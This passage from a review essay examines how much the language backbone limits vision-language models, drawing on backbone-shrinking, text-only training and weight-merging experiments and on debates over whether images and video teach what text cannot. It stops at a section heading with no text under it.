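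## Changing the language model while the vision system stays fixed

Researchers can test what the language backbone contributes to vision by changing the backbone and keeping the vision encoder and training data the same. Comparisons between released models cannot isolate this contribution. The results partly support the text-ceiling view. A larger backbone helps a model both read images and reason about them. But when researchers use text alone to improve a backbone's reasoning without changing its size, the model improves mostly on problems that need reasoning, and its reading of images stays about the same or gets worse.

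### Shrinking the backbone

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, built four vision-language models, each with the SigLIP vision encoder and a small two-layer connector. The language models came from the Qwen3 family and had 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. They trained all four on the same million or so visual examples, drawn from datasets that also supply test questions, so no model could fail a task merely because it hadn't been trained on that kind of task.

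Most scores fell only modestly between the largest backbone and the smallest, including those on ScienceQA, which depends heavily on knowledge, and GQA, a set of general questions about images. The big losses were in grounding and in judging how similar images look. Scores for grounding, where the model must locate the object that a phrase describes, fell by 48%. Scores on NIGHTS, one of the similarity tests, fell by 38%.

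One would expect nearly the opposite if the backbone supplied only knowledge and reasoning. Endo and Yeung-Levy also measured how much each task depends on the picture by testing the 8B model with and without it. A smaller backbone reduced performance more on tasks that depended more on the picture. The exception was ImageNet, in which the model names what a photograph shows. This task is impossible without the picture, yet the smallest model did very well, probably because the recognition is simple and made up a large part of the training data.

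The general pattern probably arises because the backbone also processes visual information. Its layers have to compare the encoder's vectors, find the relevant ones and connect them to the question, and a smaller backbone has less capacity for this. However, training adjusted all the parameters, so the four models may have ended with different encoders even though they started with the same one. An encoder trained with a small backbone may have learned less well.

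Endo and Yeung-Levy ran a two-stage test to find out whether a smaller backbone weakens perception or only reasoning. Qwen3-8B first turned each question into an instruction about what to look for, such as the heights of all the bars in a chart. A vision-language model then described the image following that instruction, and a text-only Qwen3 model answered from the description alone. Every vision-language model received the same instructions, and the researchers could shrink the backbone of either model while keeping the other fixed.

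Shrinking the describing model's backbone from 8B to 0.6B lowered scores by an average of 15 percentage points on the kinds of task it had trained on, and by 7 points on MMStar, a multiple-choice test from outside the training data. Shrinking the describing model lowered scores about as much as shrinking the answering model did, even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions. In mathematics, however, the describing model's size made little difference. Shrinking only the describing model also lowered MMStar scores in two other model families, by 4.3 points for InternVL2.5 (from 8B to 2B) and 5.3 points for Gemma 3 (from 12B to 4B).

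Some of this loss may occur because a small language model is bad at writing descriptions, even when it recognizes the relevant details. Results on TextVQA, which asks about text visible in photographs, suggest that this matters a good deal. The model with the 1.7B backbone scored 83.4% when it answered directly, but a 4B text model answering from its descriptions scored only 59.4%. The smaller model had apparently read much of the text but left it out of the descriptions. Examples from its training data call for answers of a word or a short phrase, so writing full descriptions was unfamiliar. However, the losses in grounding and similarity occurred without any written description, so small backbones do seem to impair perception as well.

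### The remedy for small models

Endo and Yeung-Levy suspect that ordinary visual training requires more skills than a small model can learn, such as counting, reading labels and comparing photographs. Their method, visual extraction tuning, replaces these varied tasks with a single one. A program turns each training question and its answer into a statement, and a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes a description of the image that includes the relevant details. The small model learns to produce such descriptions.

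They compared this with training on 950,000 ordinary captions, using an 8B text model to answer the questions in both cases. Adding 382,000 of the new descriptions raised the 0.6B describer's score by 5.2 points on familiar tasks and 3.6 on MMStar, and the 1.7B describer's by 4.1 and 4.6. In the full system, Extract+Think, the answering model also reasons step by step. With a 0.6B describer and a 1.7B reasoner, it scored 80.3% on familiar tasks and 46.6% on MMStar. The original 0.6B model, answering directly, scored 65.9% and 37.2%.

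More visual training of the ordinary kind can have much the same effect. A version of InternVL2.5 with a 0.5B backbone, trained on 64 million visual examples, scored 83.2% and 48.2% without a second model. It beat Endo and Yeung-Levy's 1.7B model, which was trained on about one million, by more than 6 points on both measures. The models also differ in their encoders and much else, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a backbone less than a third of the size would be unlikely to lead by that much if text ability tightly limited performance.

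### Training on text alone

Shrinking a backbone makes it worse at text and also reduces its capacity for processing images. The text-ceiling view concerns only text ability, so a better test of it keeps the backbone the same size and improves its text ability.

In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B while keeping its vision system fixed. They first trained it to imitate 114,000 long written solutions to problems in mathematics, science and coding, then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 written mathematics questions. Neither phase used images, yet the model's score on MathVista, which poses mathematical questions about pictures and charts, rose from 62.8% to 69.0%. Its score on MMMU, a broad multimodal test, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%, and on MathVision, a harder mathematics test, from 25.0% to 29.6%. On MMMU and MathVista, it outscored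 several models of similar size trained to reason with images.

When Liu and colleagues hid the images, the models could still consistently answer 308 of the 900 MMMU questions. With such questions removed, the gains on MMMU, MathVista and MathVision shrank from 3.4–6.2 points to 2.1–3.2 points, leaving a real but rather small improvement. The gains also depended on the subject. In a separate run with only the mathematical reinforcement learning, the MathVision score rose by 3.4 points, but the score on OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, rose by 1.0.

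Later work extends the result to sound and video. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about written scripts. The model's average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores rose from 39.8 to 49.4. Training the same model on actual audio and video raised the average to only 47.4 and took more than twice the computing time. The scripts came from a video dataset, so they may have carried over some knowledge of what videos contain. But when a text-only model invented all the scenarios, the average still rose by 7.7 points.

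A test in the same paper suggests why text can help so much. Cheng and colleagues took facts that nine models could all report correctly from a recording, and wrote questions that required combining two or three of them. Average accuracy was only 64.1% on questions with two steps and 62.3% on those with three. The models failed in a similar way on the geometry tests, where they could read each fact and do the reasoning but still missed the answer. If models struggle to combine facts, practice at combining written facts could plausibly fix the problem.

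The text-only training also made perception worse. Cheng and colleagues repaired this with a short phase of reinforcement learning on real audio and video, which used about 90% fewer input tokens than their full audio-visual version. Perception rose above its original level, and the model kept 93.5% of its gain in reasoning.

### Merging in a text model's weights

Researchers can also transfer reasoning without any further training of the vision-language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, started from the fact that many vision-language models and mathematical text models descend from the same base model. They left the encoder and connector alone and combined the language weights:

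merged = base + 0.9 × (vision-language − base) + 0.1 × (reasoner − base)

Each bracket contains the changes that one kind of training made to the base model. The merged model therefore keeps most of what the backbone learned from images and gains a little of what the other model learned from mathematics.

The best merge with LLaVA-NeXT, an 8B model, raised its score on the mathematical part of MathVista by 3.5 points but lowered its score on the general visual questions by 3.0. Results were similarly split on MathVerse, which presents each problem in several versions that move information from the text into the image. The merged model gained 4.8 points when the text contained most of the information and 1.4 when the image contained all of it. Idefics2, another model, gained little from most merges, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the large amount of text, including mathematics, already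 in its training.

Merging may partly restore something that visual training had removed. When Chen and colleagues replaced individual layers of LLaVA's backbone with the original text model's layers, general visual scores fell, especially for early layers, but scores on mathematical pictures rose. *PlaM* (2026) describes how weakened text ability leaves a model less able to direct its attention to the right part of an image. It puts base-model weights back into the late layers and reports better visual grounding. This is some of the better evidence that text ability can improve how a model uses an image as well as the reasoning that follows.

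In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) transferred only part of what a text model had learned through reinforcement learning. They subtracted the model's weights before that phase from its weights afterwards to isolate what changed. They kept only the strongest direction in each matrix of changes, rescaled it to the size of the full change, and merged a small fraction into Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's score rose by 6 points on MathVista and 10 on MathVerse. Merging random directions of the same size instead slightly lowered the MathVista score, so the gain depended on what the text model had learned.

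The table sets these gains beside results on tasks that depend more on reading or recognition.

| Change to the language model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge into LLaVA-NeXT (Chen and colleagues) | MathVista, mathematical questions | 25.4% | 28.9% |
| Same merge | MathVista, general visual questions | 51.7% | 48.7% |
| Same merge | MathVerse, everything in the image | 16.0% | 17.4% |
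| Merge into Qwen3-VL-8B (Ji and colleagues) | MathVerse | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Same merge | OCRBench, reading text in images | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Same merge | POPE, whether objects are present | 86.9 | 86.8 |

Ji and colleagues' gains may be somewhat inflated. They report MMStar scores of 54.8% for the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B and 59.7% for the merged model, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, measured the unmodified model at 70.0%. A difference in prompts or scoring could have lowered the unmodified model's score in Ji and colleagues' test. If so, part of the improvement on MMStar was ability the model already had.

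Even taken at face value, higher visual scores do not show that text reasoning is the only limit. Under the product formula, better reasoning raises the score even if the model's image perception does not improve, so the rise is expected under both views. The OCRBench and POPE results are more informative because these tests require little reasoning, and their scores hardly moved. Together with the shrinking experiment, they suggest that a large backbone improves image perception mainly because it has more capacity for visual processing, and that skill at written reasoning adds much less.

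### Better visual training with the same backbone

The opposite experiment keeps the same starting model and improves its visual training. Wu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to inspect wrong answers by Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of visual mathematics problems. It attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to perception errors. As with the puzzle annotations, perfect perception would probably correct a smaller share.

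The training data for perception consisted of questions, generated from detailed image captions, that a model answered correctly from the caption but wrongly from the image. Such questions isolate failures to read the image. The model was trained on these questions, then on written mathematics, then on visual reasoning. Its score rose from 70.9% to 74.5% on RealWorldQA, which tests perception in everyday scenes, and from 50.9% to 56.1% on WeMath, which tests visual mathematics.

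Wu and colleagues also report results for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the perception phase. Reasoning training alone raised WeMath by 6.0 points, and the full programme raised it by 7.4. The perception phase added only about 1.4 points, much less than the share of errors blamed on perception would suggest. Perhaps it fixed only a few misreadings, or perhaps the visual reasoning phase, which also used images, had already fixed some. The perception phase had a clearer benefit on perception itself, where reasoning training alone had lowered the MMStar score by 1.6 points.

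Standard training seems to neglect vision because it rewards correct final answers. According to *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026), this reward tracks the quality of reasoning more closely than the quality of perception, so it gives a weak signal for improving perception. Adding a reward for accurate perception improved Qwen3-VL-2B's performance on the image-heavy parts of MathVerse. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) likewise found, in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, that reinforcement learning mainly refines the middle and late layers of the network and does not improve perception uniformly.

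A small model can also learn to neglect the image when it is trained to match a stronger model's predictions word by word. *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that most words in an answer depend little on the image. The small model can therefore match the stronger one fairly well without making careful use of the image. Giving more weight to the words that do depend on the image improved results on every benchmark in that study. These gains did not require a larger backbone, which is hard to reconcile with the strong text-ceiling view.

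There is less evidence about the encoder itself. In principle it sets an absolute limit, because no backbone can tell apart two pictures that the encoder turns into identical vectors, but it is less clear how close current models are to that limit. Wu and colleagues' three-phase training beat a version that mixed all the data together, but the encoder was trainable only in the three-phase runs, so the advantage may come from the order of training or from a better encoder. Comparing the effects of shrinking the visual side and shrinking the language side would help to show how much a better encoder helps, but Endo and Yeung-Levy leave that comparison to future work.

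### Whether the results hold for larger models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect smaller effects in frontier models. If small backbones do poorly on visual tasks because they can learn only a limited number of visual skills, larger ones should do better. Text-only training may also add less to a model already trained extensively on written reasoning, as Idefics2's weak response to merging suggests.

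Results from the few tests on larger models are mixed. Chen and colleagues' merge raised most scores of the 76B version of InternVL2 by only about a point. On MathVerse, the merged model gained 3.3 points where everything was in the image and lost 0.2 where the text held most of the information, a different pattern from LLaVA-NeXT's. Cheng and colleagues trained a 30B model on text and raised its average by 2.6 points, but the whole gain came from one subtask, which rose by 26.9 points. The other eight scores fell by about half a point on average. That run left out reinforcement learning, which had produced nearly all the improvement in the 7B model, so it probably understates what text training could do at 30B.

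The specific numbers, such as the 48% loss in grounding, are therefore weak evidence about frontier models hundreds of times larger. The split between reasoning and reading images is more likely to persist, since text-only training gives a model of any size no direct practice at extracting details from an image. The geometry results for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with this. Both models were strong at written reasoning but still lost more than 10 points when the same facts came as a diagram.

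## Whether images and video teach a model what text cannot

Training on images can help a model answer purely written questions. In the best-controlled experiment so far, a model trained on real images solved more written spatial problems than an otherwise identical model given meaningless filler in place of the images. The two were about equally good at language in general. The effect seems real, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the usual argument for learning by sight, which Yann LeCun has made most forcefully.

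### LeCun's argument

LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, begins his argument with what text leaves out. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which lists him among its senior authors, calls text "a lossy compression of reality" that captures symbols well but misses much of the world's physics, geometry and causality. The paper also warns that developers are running out of good text, while video is practically endless.

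LeCun argued in a July 2026 talk in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

The next step in the argument is that the method behind language models does not carry over to continuous, noisy data. A language model picks the next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can assign a probability to every option. Video has no such list of possible next frames. Suppose a ball is about to roll one metre to the left or right, with equal probability. A model trained to minimize squared error that must predict a single position does best by predicting the middle, where the ball will not end up. In a predicted video frame, the same averaging produces a blur. The model may also use much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement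 of every leaf on a tree.

Finally, LeCun holds that an intelligent agent must foresee the consequences of its actions. This requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, and he thinks a system has to learn one by observing the world. He accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code. But he told Wired, as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (2026), that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

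Some evidence suggests that models miss things when they learn only from text. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language overview of world models, describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to make a detour. It had apparently learned what descriptions of journeys look like without learning a usable map. The study tested only one narrow kind of text, however, and a model that had also read street directories and descriptions of neighbourhoods might have done better.

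### How much data a child sees

The comparison with a child is easy to reconstruct in round numbers. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day accumulates about 16,000 waking hours in four years, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves together carry 2 megabytes a second, which is a rough assumption, the total is:

58 million seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which is half the child's total on these assumptions. A developer could match that total by doubling the amount of text.

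However, bytes measure how much data a channel can carry, not how much anyone learns from it. At 2 megabytes a second, an hour of staring at a wall and an hour of watching someone repair a bicycle both come to 7.2 gigabytes. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 22 bytes of text a second, roughly 90,000 times less, but they will learn more from an hour with a good textbook than from an hour of staring at a wall.

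The ranking also depends on the unit. Tong and colleagues sampled video at one frame per second, and an encoder of the kind described earlier turns each frame into 256 vectors. Four years of waking sight would then amount to 58 million × 256, or about 15 billion vectors, which is a thousandth of the 15 trillion text tokens. This count understates vision, since one frame per second misses most movement and a vector can hold more than a text token does. Still, a reasonable change of unit can turn vision's two-to-one lead into a thousand-to-one deficit, so we can infer very little from the byte count about which source teaches more.

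A defender of LeCun could correctly reply that repetition in visual data is an advantage, because models learn by predicting one part of their data from another and would learn nothing from pure noise. But then what matters is the amount of predictable structure that helps with later tasks, which can't be measured by counting bytes. Children who are blind from birth also grow up to be generally intelligent, so vision isn't necessary for general intelligence, although these children still hear, touch and move.

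### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each part of a scene into a vector that summarizes it. A predictor then uses the vector for the visible part to guess the vector for the hidden part. With E for the encoder and P for the predictor:

error = distance between P(E(visible part)) and E(hidden part)

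The model never has to draw the hidden part. When a glass falls off a table, people expect it to break but do not predict where each fragment will land, and LeCun wants models to predict at a similar level of detail. But an encoder could reduce the error to zero by turning everything into the same vector, and it would learn nothing, so developers have to build in a safeguard.

The most complete public demonstration that 蒋 describes is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. During training, the system hides regions of a video, such as the area around a rolling ball, and predicts an abstract representation of them. V-JEPA 2 has not clearly shown that these representations are rich enough for an agent to reason and plan in an open environment. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the extracted information is useful.

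Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind, doubts that a model should compress the world so severely. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then practised inside its own world model until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. Hafner and LeCun therefore agree that abstraction is useful but disagree about whether reconstructing pixels is a good way to learn it.

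Tong and colleagues ran experiments that bear on this disagreement, training models to generate images in several encoded forms. Encodings designed to capture meaning beat more literal compressions of the pixels, both for generating images and for answering questions about them, as LeCun would expect. But models that worked from raw pixels were only a little worse at answering questions, and slightly better than the others at predicting text.

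All of these models were transformers like those used for language. They predicted text one token at a time and produced images by diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it step by step. A diffusion model can settle on one possible outcome instead of averaging them all, so in the earlier example it could draw the ball on the left in one attempt and on the right in another. The blur comes from minimizing the squared error of a single guess, so it doesn't show that generative models are unsuited to continuous data. LeCun's complaint about wasted capacity still applies, but it is about efficiency.

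LeCun now has funding to test his alternative. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International. The company aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and it wants to work with manufacturers and with biomedical and robotics companies. LeCun has given no definite date for a first world model.

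Other researchers doubt that world models would be enough. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, said that human reasoning also involves several layers of causal abstraction and models of other people's minds, which scaling up a world model probably would not reproduce. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute pointed to metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know. She worries that "world model" will become a label for everything current AI lacks.

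### Problems on paper, and problems in a house

In July 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson pointed out to LeCun that people can solve many problems on paper. LeCun cited house cats and self-driving. These examples don't contradict each other. A proof requires only symbols, so success at proofs is little evidence of whether a model could land on a narrow shelf. A cat's agility shows that an animal can have physical skill without language, but it doesn't show that a system with language could never acquire that skill. The two men were largely arguing about which tasks a general intelligence must be able to do.

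A better test would be a problem that can be solved on paper but that sensory experience might make easier. One example is LeCun's old puzzle about interlocking gears. The answer is only a word or two, but people tend to reach it by picturing the movement. Another is a written puzzle about stacking blocks, which comes up again in the experiments below.

In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, agrees with LeCun that an AGI must be able to untie a knot or repair a car, and that such problems can't be reduced to symbols. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, for example, but they can't sweep a floor that way. However, Spiegel argues that combining models of text, images and actions will not produce general intelligence either.

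One of Spiegel's reasons is that a vector's meaning depends on how each decoder turns it into an output. Developers usually encode every modality into a shared vector space, as if each point were a concept. If separate training objectives shape the decoders, the "same" concept may mean different things in words, pictures and movements. Spiegel also questions the division into modalities itself, since a person reads a road sign with the same eyes that see the road. And he argues that models trained on human output copy finished concepts without learning how to form new ones.

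Spiegel would start with interaction. In his design, one perception system would handle text, images and video, and one action system would write, move objects and navigate, so that specialized processing could develop on its own. He accepts that this would be less efficient and might not make commercial sense while narrower models serve customers well.

Tong and colleagues provide some evidence against the worry about scattered meaning. One of their models had 256 small sub-networks, or experts, in each expert layer, and learned which ones to use for each token. It used nearly the same experts to interpret images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer, even though nobody had designed it to. The result is weaker evidence about whether words and pictures share concepts, because both tasks involve images. Most experts still specialized in text, and those that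 handled both text and images became more common only in later layers.

### Does visual training help or harm text?

Researchers used to expect modalities to compete for a model's limited capacity. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) reported more than 250 training experiments with seven modalities and models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. It extended the usual scaling laws, which predict a model's loss (how badly it predicts its data) from its size N and the amount of data D. The added term for two modalities amounts to:

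change in loss = competition (which shrinks as N and D grow) − synergy (a constant)

Under this formula, mixing modalities hurts small models and helps sufficiently large ones. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the point where the effect turns positive a "competition barrier", and notes that it follows from treating synergy as a constant. The 2023 project's law passed one test, in which a 30-billion-parameter model of speech and text significantly outperformed models of either modality alone.

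A 2025 study by Shukor and colleagues trained 457 image-text models and found little difference between designs at large scale, although early fusion did better at small scale. The study compared architectures, so it does not show what images contribute to text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* points to a flaw in several earlier studies, which mixed text-only data into paired images and captions and so changed the proportions and the total amount of data at once.

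Two studies from 2026 by the same group at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong come closer to an answer. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports on models that were all trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Some were also trained on up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, which included pieces of images and the text around them. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same whatever the share of multimodal data.

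The computing costs were less simple. According to the group's fitted curves, a model with the largest share of multimodal data, 0.3 tokens for each text token, needed only 0.899 times as much computing on pure text to reach the same text loss as a text-only model. It also had to process the multimodal tokens, so the total was:

1.3 × 0.899 ≈ 1.169

The multimodal data therefore reduced the computing needed for pure text by about 10% but raised the total by about 17%. That might help a developer who is short of text but would hurt one who is short of computing power. Papers may disagree about whether images "help" language because they hold different quantities fixed.

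The saving does not show that the pictures taught the model anything about language either, because captions are also text. In October, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of images and captions in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images. The other kept the captions but received a fixed filler vector in place of every piece of every image.

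The two models' text loss never differed by more than about 0.13% at the same size and budget. Their average scores on 15 general language tests were also close. If filler does as well as pictures, the saving in the July study probably came from the accompanying text.

### Spatial problems without pictures

The same pairs of models did differ on written spatial problems. At the largest size, the model trained with images averaged 44.25% across six groups of tasks, while the model trained with filler instead averaged 39.87%. Since the questions contained no pictures, a better ability to process images can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that visual training teaches a model something that the same text did not.

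Images had a smaller effect than scale. Increasing the model trained without visual content from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters raised its spatial score from 15.10% to 39.87%, so text was evidently enough for a model to develop most of its spatial ability. The advantage from images did not grow steadily with model size. It was 3.62 points at 128 million parameters, about 1.2 points at 590 and 874 million, and 4.38 points at 3 billion. At one of the six sizes, the model with filler did better. These results cannot safely be extrapolated to a frontier model, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random starting points to measure how much the gap varies by chance.

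Over the training of the largest model, images gave an average advantage of 2.88 points at locating objects, 3.02 at following routes and 5.19 at planning sequences of moves. The average advantage for geometry, spatial relations and physical commonsense was within 0.6 points of zero. The weak result for physical commonsense counts somewhat against LeCun's view, since most of his examples are of this kind. But the models learned from still images, which show how things are arranged and not how they move, so video would be a fairer test.

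The planning problems came from Blocksworld, in which the model must list every move needed to rearrange stacked blocks into a target arrangement. A single illegal move makes the answer wrong. The model trained with images solved 27.6% of the problems, and the model with filler solved 21.0%. The model with filler more often wrote legal plans that did not reach the target (1,121 times compared with 523), while the model with images more often attempted an impossible move, such as lifting a block that had another block on top.

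Images seem to have helped the model organize a whole plan without teaching it to respect every physical constraint, even that the bottom object in a stack is stuck, which pictures of stacked objects might be expected to teach. But many of the other model's plans that broke no rules but still failed were too short, and a longer plan offers more chances to break a rule.

### Learning from raw video

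Tong and colleagues tested video more directly. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same text plus a roughly equal number of multimodal tokens. The model trained on text and unlabelled video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model, and the one trained on text and captioned images predicted it worst.

The researchers suspect that the captions caused the harm because their language differs from ordinary web text. The model-written captions were the furthest from normal text and did the most damage. On a second, less familiar collection of text, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone, so even video may do a little harm.

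These results count against the claim that vision inevitably competes with language. They provide little evidence about whether video teaches physical intuition, since a model can predict web text well without understanding how objects move. The network's design may also have kept both the harm and the benefit to language small, because text and visual data had separate feed-forward layers. What the network learned from video could affect its text processing only through the layers that the two shared.

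*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) further trained a finished language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict the next visual vector in video clips without captions. This model and an unmodified copy then received the same training on images and text. The video-trained model scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the copy across ten image benchmarks and 2.9 points higher across four video benchmarks. Its average on 14 text benchmarks was 48.9, compared with 48.0 for the copy.

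That is encouraging for LeCun, because the gains required neither captions nor a specially designed architecture. But the model gained more on images than on video, so it may mainly have learned to take in and use visual vectors, rather than how scenes change over time. The gains also appeared within the first 30% of the video training, after which scores varied by less than half a point. If video contains a vast amount of knowledge, more of it should have kept helping. However, the model may be too small to learn more, or the benchmarks may not measure what the later clips taught.

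Video did help with one task that involves actions. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement, then used the predictions to plan short routes. The plans improved when they replaced half of the 100 billion tokens of navigation data with other data. Unlabelled video helped most, but even plain text helped. In a further experiment with 200 billion tokens in total, reducing navigation data to as little as 1% of the mixture hardly affected performance.

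This is some evidence against Spiegel's claim that interaction must come first, since the model learned most of what it needed by passively watching and reading. But the task was narrow, and the model trained on recordings of other systems' actions without choosing any movements itself. Spiegel could reasonably reply that predicting a camera's view is not the same as forming new concepts by acting. The shortage of robot data makes the stronger version of his proposal hard to test.

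### Transfer in both directions

The experiments above used small models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on its trillion-parameter model, offers some evidence at a much larger scale. According to *[MM] KIMI K2.5*, a set of Korean notes on the report, training on 10% visual and 90% text tokens from the start worked better than adding images later. This agrees with the finding in the first section that a long text-only phase makes a model less likely to use images.

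The developers then fine-tuned the model on text alone, using written examples in which program code manipulates images. This was enough to activate visual reasoning and the use of visual tools. Adding human-designed examples of visual problem-solving made the model generalize less well. *Kimi K2.5* suggests that the earlier joint training had already connected text and vision, so skills practised in text carried over. Text-only training also improved visual reasoning in the smaller models discussed in the previous section.

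Transfer also occurred from vision to text. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the model's score by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad written exam, and by 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so its gain amounts to about four more correct answers and could easily be due to chance. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

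The cause is less certain, because visual problems also give a model practice at reasoning carefully and checking its answers. The same amount of extra practice on written problems might have helped as much or more. A model given that written practice instead would be the right control, much as filler images were in the Tencent experiment.

The table collects the results on purely written tests. The Tencent figures isolate the effect of visual content best.

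| Change in training | Written test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images in place of filler (Wu and colleagues) | Spatial problems, six groups | 39.87% | 44.25% |
| Same | Blocksworld, all problems | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Same | Towers of 5–12 blocks | 12.99% | 16.62% |
| Raw video added to a language model (*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*) | 14 text benchmarks | 48.0 | 48.9 |
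| Visual reinforcement learning (*Kimi K2.5*) | GPQA-Diamond | 84.3% | 86.4% |

Text seems to help vision more than vision helps text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text raised scores on every kind of visual question, while learning to generate images had a neutral effect on other abilities. Adding text also improved the images the model generated without a written prompt. Because there was no prompt to follow, this improvement suggests that language training produced something useful for modelling images themselves.

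*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) offers a possible reason. It varied the mix of text that models were trained on before they saw any images, to trace where their later visual abilities came from. It concludes that language models acquire visual "priors", or useful expectations about visual material, from text alone, and that their core reasoning abilities carry over between modalities. People have written a great deal about what things look like and where they are, so a model trained on that text already has some of these expectations when it first receives images. That would leave less for the images to add.

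This is good evidence for a moderate version of the text-ceiling view, that text supplies much of what a model needs to reason about a visual world. It doesn't support the stronger version, because the spatial gains in the Tencent experiment were in addition to what both models had learned from the same text.

### Is the problem poor alignment between text and images?

The essay *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* argues that vision transfers weakly to text because the two kinds of data match poorly, not because of architecture or scale. An image contains millions of continuous values, while a caption keeps only a handful of concepts, so the model has to learn to connect two very different descriptions.

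Video and sound are much better aligned. When a door slams, the image and the noise occur together, so nobody has to label them. The essay therefore predicts that within perhaps five to ten years, the most powerful multimodal systems will learn mainly from video and audio, and text will serve as an interface for people.

The essay's claim that transfer between modalities has "not been observed at all" now looks too strong. The Tencent models trained with images did better at written spatial problems, though the images came with ordinary web captions and documents. Some of the strongest transfer needed no alignment. In another experiment by Tong and colleagues, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of unrelated text or unlabelled video answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions.

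A weaker claim fits the evidence better. Captions seem to be poor training data in some respects, since they slightly harmed text prediction while raw video did not, and *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* found that predicting captions was no better than predicting the next visual vector. But captions remain essential for connecting images with words, and Tong and colleagues' models needed them to answer questions about images. Better alignment might increase transfer considerably. Testing this would require training two models on the same amount of video, one with its own soundtrack and one with a mismatched soundtrack, and comparing them on written questions.

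### Video models that solve visual problems

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Veo 3, Google's video generator, could do many things for which nobody had specifically trained it, such as outlining objects, detecting edges, recognizing what an object can be used for and simulating the use of tools. It could also solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles, giving its answer as a video in which, for instance, something moves along the correct path. If language did all the reasoning, a video generator should not be able to solve such puzzles.

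The benchmark paper *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites work in which video models outlined anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later phases of a scan.

These results weaken the assumption that a model must turn a visual problem into words before solving it. But they are not evidence of intelligence without text. Veo 3 takes written prompts, so its training must have connected video with language, and what it learned from language may help it understand the instructions and succeed. It could also solve a maze using learned patterns in how things move through corridors, without any general method for finding routes. Tests on larger and more unusual mazes would help show whether it has such a method.

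Wiedemer and colleagues call maze solving an early form of visual reasoning and predict that video models will become general-purpose vision models. Both claims concern visual tasks, so they don't establish whether the same training would make a model better at a textbook physics problem. A video generator is poorly suited to testing this because it answers only in video.

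## Whether text scores and vision scores rise together

The experiments in the previous sections changed one part of a model or its training. Researchers can also compare finished models' scores across many tests. If a single ability drives everything a model does, the models that lead on written tests should also lead on visual ones. If vision needs its own advances, some models that excel at text should do badly with pictures. Scores mostly rise together, but this could happen under either view, because newer and better-funded models improve at almost everything. The exceptions are more informative, and they don't divide neatly into text and vision.

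### How well the rankings agree

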